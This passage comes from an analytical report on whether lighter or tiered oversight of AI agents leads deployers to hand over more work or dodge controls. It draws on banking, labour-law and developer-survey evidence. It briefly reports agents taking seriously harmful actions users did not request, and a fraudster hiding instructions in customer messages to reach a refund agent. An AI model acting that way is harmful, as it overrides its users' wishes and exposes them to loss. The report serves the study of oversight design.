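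Warnings seem to help somewhat. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received insecure code from a doctored version of ChatGPT. Many trusted the code, but fewer used it when given security prompts and guidelines. Evidence on incentives is thinner. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting an AI system's output quickly. In that case, a target of 60 refunds an hour effectively determines how carefully a clerk reads each one, even if the written rules require a full check.

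### What to expect in low and high tiers

Supervisors seem especially likely to become inattentive to low-tier agents, because these agents' failures are seldom visible. Suppose the retailer's research agent makes a mistake in 2% of its summaries and readers notice a quarter of them. They see one mistake in every 200 summaries. As their trust grows, they read less carefully and notice only a tenth. Now they see one in 500, and the agent appears more than twice as reliable although it hasn't changed. In Wilde's theory, accidents correct people who have become too relaxed, but these readers notice fewer of the mistakes that would correct them as they relax.

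The experiments support this prediction only in part. The 1992 study found no difference between constant reliability of 56% and 88%, so it gives no direct reason to expect people to pay less attention to an agent that fails in 1% of cases than to one that fails in 5%. It does suggest that sameness reduces attention, so a clerk who sees a steady stream of identical clothing returns may be less alert than one whose agent handles varied claims with uneven success. Lost attention also matters more in tiers that rely more on people. Agents at Gartner's first level get little human review anyway, but at the second level a human is supposed to check everything, and the safety of the whole arrangement depends on that check.

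High-tier agents have more safeguards, and the people who review their actions may each come to rely on the others. Suppose a retailer requires a clerk, a supervisor and an accountant to approve each large refund, and each would catch 80% of errors when working alone. If they remain as careful when working together, and each misses errors independently of the others, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. If each relaxes and catches only 50%, 12.5% get through. This is still fewer than the 20% that one careful clerk would miss, but the two extra approvals provide 61% less benefit than expected. If each catches only 40%, 21.6% get through, which is worse than having one careful clerk alone.

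Research on shared monitoring gives some reason to take loss of attention seriously. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to flag and to follow its incorrect instructions. Two people checking independently should have missed far fewer events. The partners may have relied on each other, but both may also have trusted the same faulty display, in which case a second person would add little even if neither relaxed. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer incorrect instructions, but not to miss fewer events.

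When Gaube and colleagues used their template to document the oversight of an AI hiring system, they found a similar weakness in that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. They did not observe the overseers at work, so they identified a risk but not how often it occurs. The simulator results for crews also don't establish how employees behave when an approval carries their name, or when they tire of approvals, as users of coding agents may.

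The retailer could reduce this reliance by asking each checker a different question. The clerk might confirm that the goods came back, while the supervisor confirms that the refund is going to the card used to buy them. Neither could then assume that the other had checked the same thing. But only one person would check each point, so if the clerk's attention lapsed, nobody else would be checking for missing goods.

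## How organisations respond to safety rules and thresholds

Most deployers are organisations, where the managers who gain from an agent's extra work may bear little of the harm it causes. A company also has checks that an individual driver lacks, such as a budget for losses, an insurance policy with conditions, and internal auditors who don't share the manager's targets. Companies could therefore offset either more or less of a safeguard's benefit than individuals would. The best evidence is about employers and banks, and none of it concerns companies that deploy AI agents.

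### Employers and their workers

Safety law places duties on employers, but accidents also depend on how careful the workers are. *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (Viscusi, 1979) models how fines affect the behaviour of both. Higher expected fines lead a firm to invest more in safe working conditions, and workers respond by taking less care. In the model, low and moderate fines still improve safety overall, but very severe ones may make it worse.

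This is risk compensation, although the law doesn't regulate the people who compensate. The equivalent at the retailer would be a clerk who checks less after a rule forces the company to install a fraud filter. But the clerk may have less caution to give up than a machine operator, who risks injury.

Viscusi also examined data from 1972 to 1975 on industries' safety investments and injury rates, and found no significant impact from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency established in 1970. But Viscusi judged OSHA's fines too low to give firms a real financial incentive. The result therefore provides little evidence about offsetting, because workers can't respond to a safety measure, such as a machine guard, by taking less care if their employer never adopted it.

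Later work found that firms do respond to enforcement. Gray and Jones examined twelve years of OSHA inspections and found that manufacturing plants broke fewer limits on workers' exposure to hazards as health inspections continued. The first inspection had the strongest effect. They counted violations rather than illnesses, so their study cannot show whether workers became less careful as conditions improved.

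### Stricter capital, riskier assets

Banks provide a more direct test of how managers respond. A bank's capital is the funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of assets and $5 of capital can lose $5 before its depositors are in danger. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to assets to make failure less likely, but Koehn and Santomero (1980), in *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk*, argue that raising this minimum can have the opposite effect.

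In one model of bank capital rules, a bank acts like an investor weighing its average return against the variability of that return. Under a stricter capital ratio, each dollar of the owners' money supports fewer assets and so earns less. A risk-tolerant bank can recover some of the lost income by moving into riskier assets with higher returns.

Suppose a bank's required capital doubles from $5 to $10 per $100 of assets. Before the change, its results typically varied by $2 a year, so a loss 2.5 times that size would have wiped out its capital. If the bank switches to assets whose results vary by $5, a loss only twice the typical size would wipe out its capital, so the bank is more likely to fail despite having twice as much. If it switches to assets whose results vary by $3, the loss would have to be 3.3 times the typical size, so the bank is safer. These figures are invented, but they illustrate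 why Koehn and Santomero could not say whether the average bank would become more or less likely to fail, though they do predict that banks would differ more in their risk of failure.

The bank in this argument offsets the rule by taking more risk to win back lost income, not because it feels safer, as a driver might. A deployer might do the same. If the retailer has to pay a clerk to approve every refund, the agent saves less money, and managers could look for more profitable and more dangerous work for it.

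Furlong and Keeley (1989), in *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk-Taking*, reach the opposite conclusion for a bank that maximises its value to its owners. *The Relationship between Bank Capital, Risk-Taking, and Capital Regulation*, a literature review, gives the usual reasoning, which is that limited liability and deposit insurance encourage banks to gamble, while capital requirements put more of the owners' own money at stake. For example, a bet that gains $10 or loses $12 with equal probability loses $1 on average. Owners with $5 in the bank would gain $10 or lose $5, because the deposit insurer covers the rest, so the bet is worth $2.50 to them. Owners with $15 in the bank would bear the whole $12 loss and should refuse the bet.

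The same limit applies to liability for damage caused by AI agents. A start-up with $50,000 in assets can lose at most $50,000 when its agent causes $5 million of damage, however strict the law is. Liability should restrain a large retailer more, if the people harmed can trace the damage to the agent and bring a claim.

### What banks did with more capital

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government offered banks new capital through the Troubled Asset Relief Program. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) studied what happened to the banks' risk-taking. An earlier draft of the study compared how banks changed after the government approved or denied their applications, accounting for the volume and quality of credit demand.

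The banks that received aid made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. They did this mostly within the same asset class, so their official capital ratios improved while their earnings became more volatile and default became more likely. This is an imperfect test of Koehn and Santomero's argument, because the government gave these banks capital instead of requiring them to raise it, and a rescued bank may expect another rescue. But it shows organisations adding risk that the official measure could not capture. If a tier depends only on an agent's payment limit, the retailer could similarly move its agent from clothing returns to electronics, where fraud may be more common, without changing the agent's tier.

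Other rules require more capital for assets that regulators consider riskier, which can push banks the other way. The Mercatus Center's *Did Basel III Regulations Dampen Lending at Large Banks?* compares the largest US banks, which faced the strictest requirements, with other large banks. Between late 2012 and the end of the study period, loans rose from 28.5% to 30.3% of assets in the first group and from 59.7% to 67.5% in the second. The share grew about 6 percentage points less at the largest banks, possibly because they moved from loans into assets with lower risk ratings. The two groups were already very different, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. If they do, the banks responded roughly as a tiered scheme intends, by doing less of what the rules treated as risky than they otherwise would have.

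Insurance could weaken that response. Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory car insurance made drivers less careful. But the terms of the cover matter. During the pandemic, US banks made government-backed loans to small businesses and did not have to set money aside for losses on them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that participating banks took more risks, mainly those that had not yet adopted stricter accounting for expected loan losses. The French government guaranteed only 70 to 90% of each pandemic loan. In *Public-Guaranteed Loans, Bank Risk-Taking and Regulatory Capital Windfall*, Nicolas, Ungaro and Vansteenberghe found that French banks kept to their usual criteria and lent more to the safest companies, though weakly capitalised banks granted more of the guaranteed loans.

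The two programmes differed in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of partial cover. Still, it seems sensible for insurers of AI agents to leave the deployer with part of each loss. The department that sets the agent's permissions would have to pay that part, instead of the finance department.

### French firms with 49 employees

Tiered controls create thresholds, unlike the bank ratio and the seat-belt laws. A deployer whose agent is close to a stricter tier has a reason to keep it below the threshold, or to make it appear to be below. French labour law illustrates both possibilities. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council to represent employees, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report details of its employment contracts to the authorities every month.

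*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. France had more manufacturing firms with about 46 to 49 employees than this pattern would predict, and fewer with 50 to 58. Firms also seemed to stay at 49 employees. Of those with 49, 12% had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47.

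Garicano and colleagues estimated from the size of the bulge, the gap and the shortage of larger firms that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Crossing the line raises a firm's costs by only about a fifth of one average worker's wage. If that is right, even a small jump in costs can produce clustering that is obvious in a graph.

They concluded that productive firms were limiting their growth, and doubted that false reporting explained much of the pattern. France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms near the threshold also invested more per worker and had their staff work longer hours, as one would expect if they needed to produce more but did not want to hire.

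Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) challenge that conclusion in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. The tax records contain the number of employees each firm declares. When Askenazy and colleagues recounted employees from payroll records, the cluster at 49 disappeared. Payroll records are harder to falsify because they cover each worker's pay and hours, and errors in them carry heavy fines. Garicano and colleagues, however, had still found a break at 50 in payroll data, though a fainter one.

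Careless counting would not produce the pattern of errors in the tax records. The share of firms declaring too few employees jumps from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 real employees become much more likely to leave out exactly one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on. This underreporting may also explain some of the earlier evidence of restraint, because a firm that has 52 employees and declares 49 will appear to invest about 6% more per worker than it does.

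Firms risked little by under-reporting their number of employees. The declared number did not affect their taxes, and labour inspectors relied on other definitions of size. But a union looking for firms without a works council could usually see only the published figure. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 49, but barely changed when the real number reached 50. Firms that under-reported later grew about as fast as the others.

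This is avoidance, since the firms escaped a burden and there is no sign that they felt safer. Some of the non-compliance was probably unintentional, because Askenazy and colleagues suspect that some managers thought the duties began at 51 employees.

If Garicano and colleagues are right, a threshold limits actual exposure. Some deployers will keep their agents smaller than they otherwise would, which reduces output but makes the agents less dangerous. If Askenazy and colleagues are right, the threshold mainly limits what deployers report. Which happens with AI agents probably depends on what the tier measures. The retailer's payment software records every refund and enforces the limit, so it resembles the payroll data. A statement that "a human reviews all refunds" resembles the declared headcount, because nobody outside the company can easily check it.

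### Banks that rate their own loans

Until 2007, German banks sorted their loans into broad risk categories and held a fixed percentage of capital for each. Regulators then let banks calculate the requirement from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. The aim was to make the rule more proportionate, so that a safe loan would no longer need as much capital as a risky one in the same category.

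Supervisors had to approve each bank's risk models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this phased approval to compare two banks' estimates for companies that had borrowed from both. Each bank estimated the probability that the company would default within a year, but only one could reduce its capital requirement by giving a lower estimate. That bank's estimate was 22 to 29% lower on average. For a typical borrower, the difference cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

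The banks probably knew that the loans were riskier than they reported, since they charged interest rates at least as high as on comparable loans under the old rules. Banks that were short of capital understated the risk more, and the mismatch between capital and losses was worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

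Few banks seem to have changed their old estimates, since the estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. The gap was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Supervisors had approved the models, so checking a classification method once does not guarantee that it will stay accurate.

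Understating the risk to reduce the capital requirement is avoidance. The banks also increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed under the old rules. That increased their exposure, but it is hard to call it risk compensation, because they lent more in response to the lower capital requirement, and the interest rates suggest that they did not believe the loans had become safer.

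A similar pattern appeared in the United States after regulators changed the rules to measure banks' trading risk more accurately. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) finds that affected banks under-reported their risk by 50% more after the change, and their reported risk fell by 35%. Banks that had under-reported more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that would have raised their capital requirement.

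### When deployers classify their own agents

Many deployers have even more freedom than the German banks, since no supervisor has to approve how they classify their agents. The EU's AI Act largely leaves companies to assess the risks of their own systems, even high-risk ones, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. An exception is AI used as a safety component of a product, which needs an external evaluation. The essay gives no figures on how often companies choose the wrong category, so the case for expecting misclassification depends on the evidence from banks and French employers.

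A company can misclassify an agent without being dishonest. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, cited in the essay, argues that the routines that make a company efficient can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. At the retailer, a product team might fill in the risk form from the agent's design document, which says that a clerk reviews every refund, while the clerk who knows this is untrue never sees the form. Having auditors test the agent, instead of the team that built it, would help with this, and US guidance to federal agencies recommends a similar separation.

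The simplest way to avoid a strict tier is to classify an agent in a lower one. The retailer could say a refund agent only advises (Gartner's second level) because a clerk clicks the final button. Suppose the retailer has ten agents that belong in a strict tier. Together they cause 20 harms a month, and strict controls would halve that to 10. If managers put three average agents in a lower tier, those three still cause 6 harms while the other seven cause 7, so the total is 13 and the offset share is 30%. But managers have the most to gain from exempting their busiest agents. If the three misclassified agents had been causing 12 of the 20 harms, the total would be 16 and the offset share 60%.

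A deployer can also split one agent into several. If the strict tier begins at $50,000 of refunds a month, an agent that pays out $80,000 could become two that pay out $40,000 each. The refunds stay the same, so this is avoidance too. Some French firms may split in a similar way. Garicano and colleagues found that the break at 50 employees was less pronounced when they added subsidiaries together into business groups. The break also appeared among firms that belonged to no group, so splitting cannot explain all of it.

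Some splits do make agents safer. The retailer might have one agent read customers' messages and another pay refunds after seeing only the order number and the amount. A fraudster who hides instructions in a message would find it harder to reach the agent that pays refunds. An auditor could tell which splits are safer by checking what the combined system can do and adding up the payments of all agents that share a task.

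Permissions added after classification are harder to categorise. If managers connect the agent to a new payment account because its low-risk label convinced them it was safe, they are compensating. If they had already planned the connection and left it off the form, they are avoiding the control. An engineer may also have added the permission to fix a problem, without anyone thinking to update the form. French firms could have more than 70 employees and still be declaring 49, so a label can stay in place long after the facts have changed. Software that suspends an agent's tier whenever someone adds a permission would address all three causes, but it would not detect that the agent's existing work had become riskier.

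### Safeguards tied to a competitor's

Some AI developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Three of the clearest clauses are these:

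| Developer and version | When it may relax safeguards | Conditions it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | It will acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; it will announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
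| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | None specific to this case |

Anthropic and OpenAI justify the clauses by arguing that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a similar model is available without them. This argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse, since a criminal needs only one unprotected model. But Williams and colleagues point out that even then, the criminal might not know about the other model or might find it hard to use.

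The argument is much weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of users. Suppose two developers have a million users each, and safeguards cut serious accidents from 100 a year to 50 at each company. If one drops its safeguards, the total rises from 100 to 150. If the other then does the same, it is no more dangerous than its competitor, but the total rises to 200. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a developer can judge a competitor's safeguards accurately, because many are confidential and developers struggle to evaluate even their own. They warn that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone.

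A developer that lowered its safeguards under such a clause would be doing less because another company does less, which is closer to crowding out in reverse. It would not be risk compensation, because the developer would not be reacting to a safer activity, or avoidance, because its own rules would allow the change. The clauses apply to developers of advanced models, so they are not evidence about deployers. However, a retailer that promises only "industry-standard" supervision of its agents has accepted a similar arrangement.

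Liability may discourage companies from using these clauses. Williams and colleagues note that a company that once guarded against a risk will find it harder to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. It also cannot always defend itself by arguing that others were just as careless. They give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine could have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

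A deployer's written tiers could have the same effect. If the retailer's policy says that refunds above $100 need human approval, dropping the rule leaves a record that a customer's lawyer can find. Managers may therefore hesitate to relax the control openly, but the policy does much less to stop them from raising the clerk's hourly target.

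## Light controls: do deployers hand over more?

A low tier lets the retailer supervise an agent less closely, as its designers presumably expected. But they may not have expected managers to notice how little effort the agent now takes and give it three times as much work. A safeguard that runs in the background could have the same effect, because it removes the prompts and waiting that used to limit how much work people could hand over.

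Nobody seems to have moved agents between tiers and recorded what their deployers did next. The closest evidence is about programmers who use coding agents. These programmers are deployers, though many have an employer who sets some of the rules.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes,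 asks a question or the user stops it.)

The longest turns also got longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so most users were not leaving the agent alone for long.

No new safeguard prompted these changes, so on their own they can't show risk compensation. Some of the rise in automatic approval probably came from users learning about the setting. Manual approval was the default, so even people who would have preferred automatic approval from the first day needed time to find it. Anthropic itself mentions this possibility.

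Trust could also explain the rise, and Anthropic interprets the gradual pace of the rise that way. A user who has seen the agent do well 200 times has good reason to think it is less dangerous than it first seemed. Records of Claude Code use by Anthropic's staff suggest that some of this trust is deserved. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

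Selection could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users stop using the product, 20 of the remaining 50 approve automatically, so the rate of automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40%. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start.

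Anthropic favors the explanation that people change how they supervise. A new user approves each step and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. If so, rising automatic approval overstates the loss of oversight. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of monitoring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions keep the work on course, but many have little to do with preventing harm. It could also be that some users approve everything while others do most of the interrupting, which would produce the same averages.

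Agents had less human supervision on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, so agents may be getting much of the extra freedom on work where mistakes are easy to undo. However, Claude made these classifications from limited context, and an average over nearly a million actions is weak evidence about the few deployers who give agents both dangerous work and a lot of freedom.

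### When software replaces the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on most of its paid plans. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The classifier is less intrusive than the approval prompts it replaced, and in Anthropic's tests it stopped more dangerous commands than people did. If the economic argument holds, deployers should have responded by handing over more to the agent.

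Exposure did grow under auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes to a project.

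Removing permission prompts would produce part of the ninefold increase even if users assigned the same tasks. Suppose a 45-minute task used to trigger a prompt every five minutes. Without the prompts, the agent runs for 45 minutes without stopping, nine times as long as before. The increase shows that people are present at fewer decisions, but not that they have chosen more ambitious work.

The 25% figure comes closer to measuring how much work people hand over, but adopters may have been more productive to begin with. If Anthropic compared the same people before and after adoption, general growth in agent use could account for some of the increase. In separate research, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Many users would therefore have been doing more with agents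 whatever happened to the prompts.

Vorwerck's customer interviews give a better idea of what people do with the time they save. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. One agent Zhou started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. Nuro's engineers had disliked the prompts, but the company had considered it too dangerous to skip them. Nuro was therefore holding back because of the danger, and a safeguard can only loosen restraint that already exists, as in Trammell's argument about AI labs. Still, Zhou had already been building a similar automatic filter, so Nuro might have expanded its use of agents even without Anthropic's.

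Auto mode partly tightened control at the payroll company Gusto, where prompts had been pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Chad Kunsman, who works on Gusto's cloud systems, chose auto mode over bypassing the checks because it offers protection at a similar pace. Kunsman still verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and Zhou does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code. These people seem to hand over more of their routine work but keep control of work where a mistake would hurt others. But Anthropic chose them for a promotional article, which would be unlikely to feature a customer whose unattended agent had deleted a database.

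The vendor reports harm in real use only for sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In that group, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. If those rates held for all sessions, and switching to auto mode raised the number of sessions by 25%, harmful sessions per 100 original sessions would fall from 6.3 to 3.0, instead of to 2.4 with no added use. The added use would therefore offset 15% of the reduction in harm. Total harm would increase only if the number of sessions grew to more than 2.6 times its old level.

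That calculation depends on its first assumption, which is doubtful because flagged sessions are a small, unusual sample. Longer sessions give the safety systems more to flag. Suppose the systems flag 1% of 100,000 manual sessions and 3% of 100,000 automatic ones. Applying Anthropic's rates gives 63 sessions with serious unrequested harm under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones we can't tell whether total harm rose or fell. Anthropic's figures therefore show that exposure grew, but not how much of the safety gain that growth cancelled.

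### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to lighten a control is to let people decide once instead of every time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected every action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

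The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the automated review.

People in this group wrote mostly cautious rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran without a prompt, which accounts for most of the fall in prompts. The remaining prompts were therefore mostly about money, deletion, messages and private data, yet people approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups let through.

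People may have felt protected because they had written a rule, which would be risk compensation. The category label may also have made a request look like something they had already agreed to. Yan's three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't separate these explanations. The participants also had no real money or files to lose. Still, the study counts against the hope that people will consider each prompt more carefully if they see fewer.

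### What people say they would hand over

Some programmers describe something like risk compensation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment (a sandbox), 81% when its access had clear limits, and 55% when safeguards restricted risky actions. Three interviewees also said they paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox.

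A sandbox can justify giving an agent more work and checking it less, since an agent that can reach only a copy of the code can't delete the original. But it gives less protection against harm from the finished work once that work is used outside the sandbox. If a programmer skims the agent's code because the sandbox protected the computer, and then adds that code to a live payment system, any security flaws in it go into the system too.

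Some people might refuse to give agents certain kinds of access even with a safeguard in place. Of the same respondents, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. A survey of 289 US adults, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), found a similar reluctance outside software. Across 45 everyday and work scenarios, many people wanted an agent to do much of a task while they kept approval or the final decision. Both surveys asked people what they would do, so neither measures how much more they hand over once a safeguard is in place.

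### The survey of 203 developers

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers who already used coding agents about their current practice as well as their preferences. The team, based mainly at North Carolina State University, recruited them through social media, referrals and the paid research site Prolific. It received 583 responses and kept 203 after removing duplicates, bots, failed attention checks and suspiciously fast answers. Most respondents lived in the United States, and half used agents every day.

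Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. They gave high ratings most often to testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often to planning (34%) and to security and compliance (39%). The activity explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers explained about 28%. Tiered schemes rely on people adjusting an agent's autonomy to the task, but some developers in this sample gave agents a lot of autonomy in almost every activity and others in almost none. If a company leaves the choice of tier to individual judgement, the tier may therefore depend more on who chooses it than on what the agent does.

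Wu and colleagues coded 175 answers from developers to an open question about what would make them willing to grant agents more autonomy. In 66% of the answers, developers asked for more reliable agents. But in 59%, they asked for at least one of three other things: agents that stay within set limits, that show what they are doing, or whose actions people can undo. One developer wanted to set exactly what an agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". This developer would supervise less because of a permission limit. That would do no harm if the limit stopped every serious mistake that supervision used to catch.

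About 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figures for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Developers who checked most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve some type of action without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others).

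Wu and colleagues then looked for the opposite of risk compensation by asking whether developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it by examining requests more closely or using more safeguards. They paired the 11 activities with seven types of action, and in 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, though the correlations were weak to moderate. They also paired the activities with safeguards, such as restricted access and extra human review, and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs.

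The null result is evidence against this kind of offsetting, because if developers gave agents more freedom after restricting their access, those with restrictions should have reported higher autonomy. However, each respondent answered only once, and opposing effects can cancel out in such data. Suppose cautious developers rate their agents' autonomy at 2 without a sandbox and 3 with one, while relaxed developers rate it at 3 without a sandbox and 4 with one. If all the cautious developers use a sandbox and none of the relaxed ones do, everyone reports a 3. The survey would find no association, even though a sandbox raises every developer's rating by one point. A sample of about 200 could also miss a small effect.

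The 48 positive pairs are just as hard to interpret. Granting more autonomy could lead people to stop reading requests, or tiring of requests could lead them to grant more autonomy. A trusting or hurried person might do both. The two questions may also partly measure the same thing, because giving an agent freedom is similar to not checking it closely. Wu and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since autonomy in documentation and research was not associated with unchecked approvals.

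Wu and colleagues' findings on awareness of risk show why it is hard to infer causes from their data. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. Hearing about such problems presumably does not make people careless. Heavy users are more likely both to hear about them and to approve actions out of habit, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some other difference between the groups must explain it, unless hearing about these problems somehow reassures people.

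To learn whether lighter controls lead deployers to hand over more, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after their controls changed, ideally alongside others whose controls stayed the same. Wu and colleagues' survey is more useful for deciding what such a study should examine. Unchecked approvals were most common among the developers who delegated the most, so if a low tier does lead people to delegate more, closer checking of individual actions may not make up for it.

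### How a weak rule can lower safety

A light requirement on one party can also change what another party does. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari model this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety. A specialist, such as the vendor of the retailer's refund agent, then adapts the system and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. In the simplest version of the model, safety is the only quality that matters.

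Write *d* for the level of safety the developer reaches and *s* for the final level, so the specialist adds *s* − *d*. Suppose revenue is 2*s*, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Then:

*developer's payoff = s − d²*

*specialist's payoff = s − (s − d)²*

Without rules, the specialist adds safety until the next unit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. Setting the derivative of its payoff to zero gives 1 − 2(*s* − *d*) = 0, so it adds 0.5 whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this, so it chooses *d* = 0.5 to maximize its own payoff, *d* + 0.5 − *d*². Final safety is 1, and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

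Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.8, below the 1 that the market already delivers. The developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.8 alone. The specialist will do so because it earns a profit of 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, whereas leaving the market would earn it nothing. The developer receives its 0.8 share of revenue at no cost, more than the 0.75 it earned before, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

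| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Specialist 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer 0.1, specialist 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
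| Developer 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

This is crowding out, and the offset share can't be used to measure the result. A floor of 0.8 would have changed nothing if both firms had behaved as before, so there was no expected improvement to offset.

With these numbers, any floor on the specialist between 0.75 and 1 lowers safety. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A floor of 1 or above requires at least as much safety as the product would have had without the rule. A floor of 1.2 makes the product safer, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and the specialist earns nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety.

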